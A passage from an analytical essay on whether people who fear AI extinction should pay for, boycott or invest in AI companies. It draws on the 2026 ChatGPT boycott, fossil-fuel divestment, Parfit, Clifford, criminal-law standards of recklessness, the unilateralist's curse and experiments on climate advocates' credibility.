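Customers reacted to OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% in a day, according to Sensor Tower data reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on business as unclear, and figures from the boycott campaign, QuitGPT, don't resolve the question. Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* noted that the campaign's total of 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the news online. The organisers later claimed 4.5 million supporters, over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions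 and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. Nobody has verified these numbers. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, so the claimed fall in market value is about 31 times the lost annual revenue. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the claim can't be checked against a share price.

Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimated that if a much larger boycott drew 10 million people away, 5% of them paying users, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. He also noted that ChatGPT's share of the American market for mobile chatbot apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, mostly before the campaign existed. The decline continued afterwards. Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026) uses a different measure, from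 Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users above 50% at the start of the year and at 46.4% at the end of May. Nobody can tell how much of this was due to the boycott and how much to better competitors. Meanwhile, the market was growing so quickly that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

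For someone who fears extinction, where the customers went matters more. Card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) show that the number of consumers paying for Claude rose by 75% between January and June. If the 200,000 cancellations were real and the money had left AI altogether, the boycott would save 24,000 lives a year at DanielW's price. If all the money went to Anthropic, the benefit depends on how much safer Anthropic is. One forum commenter guessed that a dollar given to Anthropic does 75% as much harm as a dollar given to an average AI company. On that guess, the boycott would save 6,000 lives a year. A commenter who thinks Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI, by making AI development respectable among people who worry about safety, would count the boycott as a loss.

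The historian Rutger Bregman thought easy switching was the campaign's great strength. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, like the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, which had a single target. He uses AI every day and recommended that readers try another chatbot. Michael Dickens responded to an earlier version of this argument in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (2026). He objected that Bregman had given only one example and no evidence that the bus boycott had been an important cause of the end of segregation. But Dickens wouldn't discourage anyone from boycotting ChatGPT, because he thought reducing OpenAI's revenue was good for the world.

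Another participant wondered about the free version. When free users leave, OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions, but its user numbers also become less impressive to investors. Bregman wanted free users to leave as well, because their conversations help improve the product. OpenAI spends heavily to grow, so the investors' reaction probably matters more to it than the savings on computing, but nobody in the discussion had figures.

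### Boycotting all of it

Someone who thinks every leading AI company endangers the world can't follow Bregman's advice to keep a boycott narrow and easy. The easy alternative to one company's chatbot is another's, so they would have to give up chatbots altogether.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, proposed a boycott anyway. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), published on September 9, 2026, cited a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Marcus doesn't worry much about extinction, because he thinks people are too resilient and too widely scattered. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote, and he feared engineered diseases, wars that start with disinformation, and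 attacks on infrastructure. Critics like him, who doubt extinction but still demand abstinence, puzzled DanielW. But Marcus can be consistent, because he believes the catastrophes he does expect are bad enough to justify a boycott. He would end it once the companies made their systems trustworthy.

Marcus expected people to object that China would build dangerous AI anyway, and answered that the United States should make a deal with China. Such a deal would be up to governments, though a boycott by American customers might help bring one about by making the industry weaker or less popular. A boycott could also leave Chinese companies with a larger share of the market, and Marcus doesn't say which he expects.

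People who fear extinction from AI have debated a boycott since at least 2023, when OpenAI began selling subscriptions. Supporters point out that many animal activists are vegan and some climate activists don't fly, and they think boycotting helps people to be taken seriously. Opponents mainly argue that laws and safety research matter far more than anyone's $20 a month, and that people who understand chatbots and work faster with them will be better at working on both. One participant thought a boycott would make more sense if it were part of an organised movement with a clear aim, which AI safety then lacked.

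In the 2026 thread, DanielW responded to a similar argument by saying that refusing and lobbying aren't alternatives, because refusing makes the industry easier to regulate. His critic agreed that refusing helps in this way, but thought the effect too small to notice beside investors' enthusiasm and the productivity that AI offers. Neither had an estimate of the effect's size. A useful estimate would compare an hour spent persuading people to cancel with an hour spent campaigning for a particular law, because activists who organise a boycott have to choose how to spend their time, even if a person who merely cancels does not.

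#### Whether divestment worked for fossil fuels

DanielW cited fossil fuel divestment as evidence that refusal works. Pension funds, public institutions and private savers had sold their holdings, and he thought this had moved money towards solar and wind power, made them cheaper and so made regulation easier. One user replied that investors never ruin an industry by "spontaneously ignoring the dollar bills on the sidewalk", and that only laws and legal risks do. Another argued that divestment became possible because solar panels and batteries had become cheap in the 2010s. In this user's view, institutions promised to give up fossil fuels around the time they could do so without losing money, so the promises achieved almost nothing. The user added that AI has practically no substitute.

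The timing of divestment promises fits both the view that cheap solar power caused divestment and the view that divestment helped to lower solar prices. On the first view, the promises should come after prices fell; on the second, some should come before, but many more would follow as prices fell further. DanielW pointed to parts of the United States where people are friendlier to fossil fuels and alternatives have developed more slowly. Those places may also have more oil, different laws or less sunshine, so the comparison doesn't show what effect divestment had.

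He also argued that AI has substitutes, since companies often use it in place of specialised software, office staff or the interns who review legal documents. If so, they could go back to those substitutes, at some cost. AI still differs from energy, because a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant without the carbon, whereas a customer who wants what only the most capable AI can do has nowhere safe to buy it. A person who fears only the largest models is in a better position, because a smaller model can handle many everyday tasks. If enough customers asked for smaller models, companies might have less reason to build the dangerous ones. Buying smaller models would be the closest equivalent to buying solar power, though much of the money would still go to companies that build both kinds.

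### Shares

Buying shares on a stock exchange usually sends no money to the company, because the buyer pays whoever is selling them. DanielW insisted on this point, although he had begun the thread by asking why people who fear AI invest in it. He said that buying shares second-hand isn't investment in the economist's sense, and that ordinary savers have very little direct effect on AI development. Selling shares is mostly a signal, and matters most when the seller is a fund that would otherwise have supplied new capital. So his price of $2,000 a life applies to a venture capitalist who funds a new laboratory, but not to someone with a pension.

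Buying a company's shares helps it indirectly by slightly raising the share price, which lets the company raise the same amount of money, or pay its staff in shares, while giving up less of the business. The opponent used this reasoning to defend his plan to buy index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of companies. He estimated that over 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, belonged to firms that would use additional investment to try to build the most advanced AI, and he expected his purchase to help them by a tiny amount. In return, he would have more savings, which would give him more time for safety research and for calling his representative in Congress, as well as money for himself.

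A company's first sale of shares to the public often includes new shares, and the money paid for those goes to the company. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June 2026, as OpenAI moved towards such a sale. Buying new shares in the offering would fund OpenAI, but the money from buying the same shares a week later would go to an earlier buyer. Even buying in the offering may make little difference if other investors are ready to take the shares.

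The forum model gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether shares are new or second-hand. In that model, $6 billion of safety work offsets $66 billion of spending on AI development, so each dollar of development requires about nine cents of safety work. If buying $10,000 of new shares leads to $10,000 of extra development, the investor owes about $900. If buying $10,000 of second-hand shares leads to $100 of extra development, which is only a guess, the investor owes about $9.

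#### Getting rich from AI to make it safe

Some people argue that even a perfectly altruistic person who fears AI should own shares in the companies building it. A user in DanielW's thread thought the biggest advantage was being able to buy computing power just before and during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If AI advances quickly, the shares soar, and safety researchers have money when they most need it.

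DanielW objected that betting on everyone's death is foolish even for someone who is right, since it is better to be alive with $10 than dead with a billion. That is true, but the plan is to spend the money while it can still help prevent the catastrophe.

The plan doesn't require AI shares to do better than other shares on average, which an investor with no special knowledge has little reason to expect. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to double or become worthless, while some other investment keeps its value. Either way, $100 is worth $100 on average. Now suppose a dollar of safety work does three units of good if AI booms and one if it doesn't. The safe investment does

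½ × 100 × 3 + ½ × 100 × 1 = 200

units of good on average, and the AI shares do

½ × 200 × 3 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 300.

But if a boom leaves so little time that money can hardly help, a dollar might instead do one unit of good in a boom and three otherwise. The AI shares would then do 100 units of good and the safe investment 200. An investor who expects AI to go from useful to lethal within months should therefore give the money away now, while one who expects several years of warning has a better case for holding the shares.

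Both sums assume that the investor really gives the money away. The user who proposed the plan also worried that a person with a large stake in AI might look for reasons to oppose a pause, and suggested keeping the stake small enough that a crash in AI shares wouldn't ruin the investor. That helps, but a stake too small to tempt anyone won't pay for much computing power. Many of these investors say they want a pause, yet their shares would probably fall on the day one was announced.

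## Whose estimate of the risk should set the bar

DanielW would set a higher bar for an investor who fears extinction from AI than for one who thinks AI is harmless, even if they buy the same shares. This rule looks like a weak way to protect everyone else, because the investors who worry least would face the lowest bar.

A simpler danger than AI makes the problem easier to see. Anna and Ben look after identical dams. At each dam, opening the gate will save one person stranded upstream, but if the gate breaks, ten people downstream will drown. Anna thinks her gate is 50% likely to break, Ben thinks his is 1% likely to, and both open them. By her own estimate Anna causes

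10 × 0.5 = 5

expected deaths to save one life. By his, Ben causes only 0.1. Opening a gate is worthwhile if the chance of a break is below 10%.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Suppose both gates hold, so Anna and Ben have each saved a life and hurt nobody. In Parfit's terms, both acts were *objectively right*, meaning right given all the relevant facts, whether or not they were *subjectively right*, meaning right given what Anna and Ben had reason to believe. Parfit thought objective rightness had little practical importance, because nobody can be guided by facts they don't have. It also has little to do with blame. A utilitarian can say it was objectively wrong for Hitler's parents to have him, and not blame them at all.

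In his 1988 draft, Parfit based subjective rightness on what people *ought* to believe, and noted that other definitions use what they actually believe. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains the separate names he later gave these two ideas. An act is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing the person's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing the beliefs that the available evidence gives the person decisive reasons to hold were true.

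Suppose the inspection reports on both dams support a 20% chance of a break. On that evidence each gate would kill two people on average to save one, so Anna and Ben both acted wrongly in the evidence-relative sense. Only Anna also acted wrongly in the belief-relative sense. She was willing to trade five lives for one, which is a good reason to think worse of her. But the people living below Ben's dam were in just as much danger, and they would have wanted someone to stop him too.

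If the reports instead support a 1% chance, both gates should be opened. Anna still shows a worrying willingness to sacrifice others, but holding her to a bar based on her own estimate would leave somebody stranded, so it would be better to show her the reports.

DanielW's principle is therefore about the belief-relative sense, and in that sense it is right about Anna. With AI it is harder to say what the evidence supports, because well-informed people read the same evidence and put the risk at 1% or at 50%. Perhaps both estimates are reasonable, in which case someone who believes 1% and takes a risk has made no mistake that others can point to. Or perhaps the evidence doesn't support both, and at least one of these people has been careless. A critic who wants to blame only those with the higher estimate has to assume that both estimates are reasonable.

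Parfit imagines running upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath. He feels that he has been negligent if the baby is all right, but has done something terrible if it has drowned. Parfit thought this feeling natural but mistaken, since blame shouldn't depend on luck. (He went on to doubt that anyone deserves blame in the deepest sense.) If he was right about luck, an AI developer who takes a reckless gamble can't defend it afterwards by pointing out that everyone survived.

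#### The shipowner

The Victorian mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea and doubts that it is seaworthy. Because it suits him to think the ship is safe, he dismisses his suspicions about the builders and contractors until he sincerely believes it. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford says he is guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been guilty even if the ship had arrived safely, and would "only have been not found out" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017).

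A bar set by personal belief would excuse the shipowner. He expected almost no harm when the ship sailed, so almost any benefit would have justified the voyage. The bar would be much higher for a second owner who inspected the same ship, found the rot, worried about it and let it sail anyway. The second owner may well be worse, but the first got his low estimate by refusing to inspect the ship. Likewise, someone whose p(doom) is low because they looked into the arguments and found them weak is in a different position from someone who never looked because doing so might have ended their career.

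### What the law asks of people who know

Criminal law deals with the same difference. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's model for state laws, people act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". They act *negligently* when they should be aware of such a risk and aren't. Either way, the lapse must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Negligence isn't enough for a crime that requires recklessness, so if the gates had broken, Anna might be guilty of such a crime while Ben was not.

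So the law treats awareness of a risk as making things worse, but awareness alone isn't enough to convict someone. The risk must be unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the drafters' example of a surgeon, who may knowingly create a substantial risk for a proper purpose. There must also be a substantial risk that the person's own conduct will cause the harm. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% who buys a chatbot subscription is aware of an enormous danger, but hardly of a substantial chance that the subscription will cause it.

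The Code also limits ignorance as a defense. If a crime requires knowledge of a fact, a person who is aware of a high probability that the fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. *Willful Blindness* (Childs, 2024) quotes the Supreme Court's 2011 version of this rule, which applies only if the defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. That case, *Global-Tech Appliances*, was a civil case about a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. In a 1993 drugs case that Childs also quotes, the question was whether a defendant strongly suspected what was in a suitcase and took care not to find out.

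This rule covers a developer who cancels a safety test for fear of what it would reveal, but not one who never suspected anything. It might not cover Clifford's shipowner either, since he sincerely believed the ship was sound by the time it sailed. A prosecutor would have to argue that he was negligent, or that he was reckless earlier, when he had doubts and chose to suppress them. Clifford's standard is harsher than the law's. That may be reasonable, because courts need proof of what someone was thinking before sending them to prison, while the rest of us are only deciding whom to trust.

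### Punishing people for looking

A higher bar for those who know about a danger gives everyone else a reason not to find out. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested a similar idea with an experiment on whether mock jurors punish a company more if it has weighed a safety risk against the cost of removing it. He later summarised the results, and those of a sequel, in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

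The first study had 489 jury-eligible participants. Each group read a different account of a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car. In every account the company kept the design, people died, courts awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company then fixed later models. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, which are awarded in addition to compensation to punish the defendant, and decided whether to award any and how much.

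One company did no analysis and thought there might be some risk, but didn't believe it would be significant. Other companies worked out the value of the lives at stake and decided the redesign cost too much. The last two rows of this table come from the sequel, which had 206 participants.

| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
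| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar studies had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

American road safety regulators used the $3 million figure at the time. The company that adopted it valued its customers' lives almost four times as highly as the company that used court awards, and faced a median award nearly three times as large. Viscusi suspects that participants took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. He wrote in his 2000 abstract that a company's analysis also made punitive damages more frequent, but he later reported no change in frequency from the $800,000 analysis, so the finding about the size of awards is firmer.

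The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the findings for the sake of argument but questioned Viscusi's explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the deaths, so hindsight can't explain why some companies fared worse than others. He thought the results might instead reflect a conflict between cost-benefit analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. That seems plausible. The company in the first row had underestimated a risk, while the companies in the next two rows had counted the deaths and decided not to pay to prevent them. A participant who punished those two more was making roughly the law's distinction between negligence and recklessness.

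The engineer's study is harder to explain that way, because it played no part in the design. The engineer's company still faced a median award three times that of the company that never assessed the risk, although one could argue that it should have listened to its engineer. The awards also came from individuals responding to short written cases, without the deliberation of a real jury.

Some real verdicts resemble the experiment. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu burned six people. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, and GM had estimated the benefit in a memo at about $2.40 a car or less. GM was right to compare costs and benefits, but it valued a life at only about $200,000, which was far too low. Using the $7 million that economists then favoured, Viscusi calculates a benefit of $77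 a car, well above the cost of moving the tank.

Viscusi thinks that verdicts like this taught car makers to stop weighing the costs and benefits of safety measures. GM investigated an ignition defect that had killed at least thirteen people, and its 315-page report in 2014 mentioned no safety studies of the switch. The company had discouraged staff from using the word "defect", and managers practised what became known as the GM nod, in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. Fear of juries may explain these habits, but companies also have other reasons for not wanting to hear about expensive faults.

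The incentive is easy to reproduce with AI. Imagine that a company puts the risk from its new model at 5%, and that its bar forbids releasing anything above 10%. A test would reveal either that the true risk is 20%, which has a one in four chance, or that it is zero:

¼ × 20% + ¾ × 0% = 5%.

The company can always release the model if it skips the test, but must give up the release one time in four if it runs it. A company that wants to sell the model and follows its bar exactly therefore does best by not testing. Everyone else would much prefer the test, because it removes the whole 5% risk, even though it blocks one release in four.

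For cars, Viscusi proposed barring plaintiffs from using a company's risk analysis against it, provided the analysis followed the government's methods. One could also count easily available tests as part of the evidence, whether or not anyone ran them. Then a company that ran the tests would face no higher bar than its competitors, and none could benefit from refusing to run them.

### The least worried go ahead

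Even if everyone looks carefully and nobody deceives themselves, estimates will differ. Suppose five AI developers put the chance that their next system will cause a catastrophe at 2%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 60%. They agree that nobody should build a system with a risk above 10%, and each goes by its own estimate. Three stop and two carry on.

The five estimates average 23%, and the middle one is 15%, so by either measure the group thinks the risk is too high, but two of the developers still build the systems. Urging developers to act on their beliefs wouldn't help, because all five already do. The two that remain average 5%, and will probably spend less on precautions than the three that left. They may also take over the others' customers and staff.

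Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this goes wrong even among people who care only about the common good. When any one member of a group can launch a project that affects everyone, the decision falls to whoever thinks best of it. That person is more likely than the others to have overestimated its value. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches it is

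1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one example, a project is worth −1, and each person's estimate of its value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

When many people could each take a risky action alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" names this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually paid too much. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits there but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants ruined large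 areas of farmland.

The curse is much weaker for the aggregate risks DanielW had in mind. If a million people could each add a millionth of some harm, and 16% of them wrongly think it worthwhile, they do 16% of the harm. If each of five developers could cause a whole catastrophe alone, the same error rate gives a 58% chance that it happens. The selection problem is therefore a serious objection to letting AI developers judge their own risks, but a minor one to letting readers judge whether to pay for a chatbot.

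#### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. Those people might begin by sharing what they know. If the developer whose estimate is 2% has seen a safety result that the others haven't, their estimates may converge once it explains the result. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

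Someone who can't consult the others can still take their likely judgments into account. A bidder at an auction should ask what the object is probably worth if theirs is the highest bid, and then bid less. Similarly, a person considering a risky project should ask how good it is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the effect when projects are as likely to be bad as good and the errors in people's estimates vary as much as the projects' values. Someone acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This raises the bar for the optimist, which is roughly the reverse of what DanielW asked for.

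Finally, people can keep their own opinions and let a group decide what they do. They might obey an existing law, hold a vote, or, if they can't hold one, imagine how it would go. All five developers would stop under a majority vote, since three think the risk is too high. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, although people are unlikely to adopt it. Biologists found a better solution in 1974, when a large group agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, in California, settled on guidelines the following year.

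One objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. They reply that people may remember those who were right to act alone better than those who were wrong. They add that earlier generations deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have corrected another bias. Neither reply shows that conformity would have worked better in the past. But leaking a document differs from building something that might kill everyone, because Ellsberg's critics would have been around to learn from his mistake.

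The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member then decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. A rule that nobody may build AI until the most frightened person agrees would also be biased, but towards doing nothing.

### George and the keener chemist

Stopping seems pointless to a developer who expects someone less careful to take its place. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example of this reasoning in 1973, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that if George refuses, the job will go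 to a man with no scruples, who will push the research along with more enthusiasm.

A utilitarian would apparently tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams disagreed. He argued that we are each specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that utilitarianism requires George to set aside the convictions he has built his life around as soon as other people's plans mean that following those convictions would make the overall outcome worse. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

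Some philosophers find the appeal to integrity self-indulgent, because George would keep a clear conscience even if the keener man's weapons killed more people. The answer also depends on what George is committed to. If he mostly wants fewer such weapons in the world, he might take the job and work slowly without betraying anything he cares about, although he would be deceiving his employer. If he is committed to having no part in making them, he can't take the job without betraying that commitment. Williams's argument applies in the second case, whether George thinks the weapons are 1% or 50% likely to end in disaster.

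The colleague's argument from *replaceability* also needs more facts than he offers. Say George's work would do harm g, the keener man's would do harm k, and the probability that the laboratory fills the post if George refuses is r. Taking the job changes the total harm by

g − r × k.

If the other man would do three times as much harm as George, George helps by accepting as long as r is above a third. If the other man would do only a tenth more, r must be above 91%. But if George takes the post and another weapons laboratory hires his keener rival, both of them make weapons, and George has added all of g, the harm from his own work.

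George's fear of the weapons changes the size of this sum but not its sign, just as p(doom) did for the researcher who studied a chatbot they had paid for. So anyone who wants a dangerous job can use this argument, however worried they are, and AI companies use it to defend their own work. They also have strong reasons to overestimate r and k.

A case in Parfit's draft helps with the question of blame. Someone poisons a traveller's water bottle. A second person punctures the bottle to save the traveller from the poison, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Parfit says this second person was trying to save a life. George deserves similar credit if he takes the job to slow the research down, even if he fails, but not if he wants the salary and mentions the keener man when his friends object.

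Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. The project finished the bomb without him. His departure may have been right, but it removed one of the people most likely to argue inside the project against using the bomb.

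### One bar for everyone

A common bar for AI would work like a speed limit. Drivers who are sure they can drive safely at twice the limit still have to obey it, and nervous drivers are free to go slower. The bar would set one maximum risk and apply one shared estimate of the risk to everyone, so nobody could get permission by believing the risk is lower.

The result depends on how the group arrives at its shared estimate. Here are the five developers again, with two possible limits.

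| Whose estimate counts | Who builds if the limit is 10% | Who builds if the limit is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | Those at 2% and 8% | Those at 2%, 8% and 15% |
| The middle estimate, 15% | Nobody | All five |
| The average, 23% | Nobody | Nobody |
| The highest, 60% | Nobody | Nobody |

A common bar isn't always stricter. If the limit is 20% and the middle estimate is below that, even a developer who expects a catastrophe may build. Most people would think that developer monstrous for going ahead, and DanielW's principle still applies here. The common bar determines what others may prevent, but a person's own estimate can give them a reason to stop sooner. Someone who thinks the limit much too lax shouldn't treat it as permission. But a developer who puts the risk at 2% has no right to exceed the limit because it feels confident.

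Choosing who contributes to the shared estimate is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to launch a project leaves out people who could have acquired the means but decided early on that it was a bad idea. Many of those most afraid of AI never founded an AI company, so a vote among AI companies leaves them out. It also leaves out the billions of people who would die in the catastrophe.

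The shared estimate can become more optimistic when worried developers withdraw. With all five present, the middle estimate is 15%, which is above a limit of 10%. If the developer at 60% closes, the middle of the remaining four is 11.5%. If the one at 30% closes too, it falls to 8%, and the remaining three are all allowed to build, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. To avoid this, the group has to keep counting the estimates of developers who have left.

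## Public example, credibility and hypocrisy

DanielW expected more of people who warn others in public than of everyone else. He could forgive a climate activist for cooking a steak over coal at home, but not for holding a public contest for the best coal-fired steak, even if the contest burned very little coal. He added that nobody would mind if an activist held a contest for the best veggie burger cooked with solar power.

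DanielW objected that the steak contest makes coal look appealing, so other people burn more of it, and that it undermines the activist's own message. He thought both effects were larger for well-known people, because the public treats them as authorities. His opponent declined to discuss the steak, saying he didn't share DanielW's intuitions about activism, so neither of them asked how large the effects are.

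Publicity can easily matter more than the money a contest spends. Suppose a contest like Unslop spends $3,000 on AI and 10,000 people hear about it. If 1% of them buy a year's subscription at $20 a month that they wouldn't otherwise have bought, AI companies receive another $24,000. If only one person does, the companies receive another $240. The publicity brings in more than the contest's own spending if more than one in 800 of the people who hear about it subscribe as a result. But people who follow AI fiction contests probably use AI already, so even one in 800 may be too many to expect.

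A critic's praise may also persuade more people than an advertisement would, because the critic has no obvious reason to flatter the product. Readers may instead decide that AI can't be very dangerous if the people who fear it are having fun with it. A researcher could test this by telling two groups of readers about a critic who predicts extinction, telling only one group that the critic runs an AI writing contest, and comparing how many in each group try AI, believe in the danger and support regulation. Nobody seems to have done this for critics of AI, but researchers have run several similar experiments on climate advocates.

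### The scientist with the high energy bill

An audience member once asked Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy, why he should listen to her when she had flown to the meeting. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, Attari recalls that the question felt underhanded, because her findings had nothing to do with how she travelled. She and two colleagues, David Krantz and Elke Weber, still investigated whether audiences care about such behavior.

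In their first study, from 2016, Americans read about how a leading climate researcher lived and about the researcher's advice to an audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports about 3,000 participants, while Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* reports about 5,000. Participants rated the researcher's sincerity, authority and advice, and the team combined the ratings into a credibility score from −1 to +1. A researcher who admitted to a large home and a high energy bill scored 0.00 on average, and one with a modest home and a low bill scored 0.55. Frequent flying reduced credibility less, perhaps because people saw it as part of the job. Buying carbon offsets restored only some of the lost credibility.

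Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the experiment with 3,646 participants, but had the researcher also recommend one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. His credibility averaged 0.51 if he used little energy at home and 0.07 if he used a lot. His high energy use also reduced support for five of the policies by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, as if one participant in five had moved one step towards opposition. The sixth policy, more renewable energy, was popular whoever recommended it, and its support fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance.

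A large loss of credibility therefore went with a small loss of support. Attari and colleagues also report that 26 of the 34 participants who found the researcher least credible opposed a carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. But someone who hates carbon taxes may distrust anybody who proposes one. The team randomly assigned the energy bills but not the credibility ratings, so the 0.2-point difference is a better guide to the effect of the researcher's conduct.

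The same paper includes a study of whether a researcher can win back lost credibility. Its 1,772 participants read about a researcher who still flew or used a lot of energy, or who had partly or completely reformed. Complete reform at home meant moving to a smaller house with better insulation and solar panels, while partial reform meant efficient light bulbs and a thermostat change. Both restored his credibility to about the level of a researcher who used little energy. This suggests that audiences don't judge people by how much harm they avoid, since light bulbs save far less energy than a smaller house.

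### Can an advocate be too good?

An advocate with a spotless life might annoy people who can't match it. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested this with a fictional advocate, Katherine Branner, who recommends a renewable electricity plan that costs about 10% more than the standard one. Half the participants read that she was a scientist giving a talk, and half that she was a neighbour. They recruited 2,362 people and kept 2,204 after removing those who were probably outside the United States.

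Branner lived in one of three ways. The wasteful Branner was in the bottom 5% for energy efficiency, ate a lot of meat and had made no effort to fly less. The moderate one was in the top half, had cut down on meat and avoided flying when she could. The austere one was in the top 1%, ate no meat or cheese and always avoided flying. Participants rated her credibility from −1 to +1 and their interest in the plan from 1 to 5.

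| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility as a scientist | Credibility as a neighbour | Interest after hearing the scientist | Interest after hearing the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Austere | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The austere Branner was no more credible than the moderate one. She drew slightly less interest in the plan, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. A critic who gives up AI altogether may therefore be no more persuasive than one who uses it sparingly.

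A wasteful lifestyle reduced interest in the scientist by about half a point and in the neighbour by less than 0.2. This supports DanielW's view that well-known critics should be more careful. But the advocate's expertise raises the bar here, not how frightened she is. An obscure person who is sure that AI will kill everyone has less credibility to lose than a famous professor who puts the risk at 5%.

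The results are harder to interpret because the moderate and austere Branners had both signed up for the plan they recommended, and the wasteful one hadn't. Participants may have concluded that if she wouldn't pay 10% more for renewable electricity, the plan wasn't worth it, and they may not have minded her meat or her flights.

### Bad examples and good ones

None of these experiments included a group who heard the advice without learning about anyone's conduct, so the gap might come from good examples helping or from bad examples hurting. Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon (2024) included such a group in *Leading by example from high-status individuals*. They asked 1,267 people, chosen to represent the British population, to imagine an interview with a politician or celebrity who calls for new technology, international agreements and changes in behaviour. The leader had either changed their own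 behaviour two years earlier or not yet done so. A separate group read a report with the same content but no leader.
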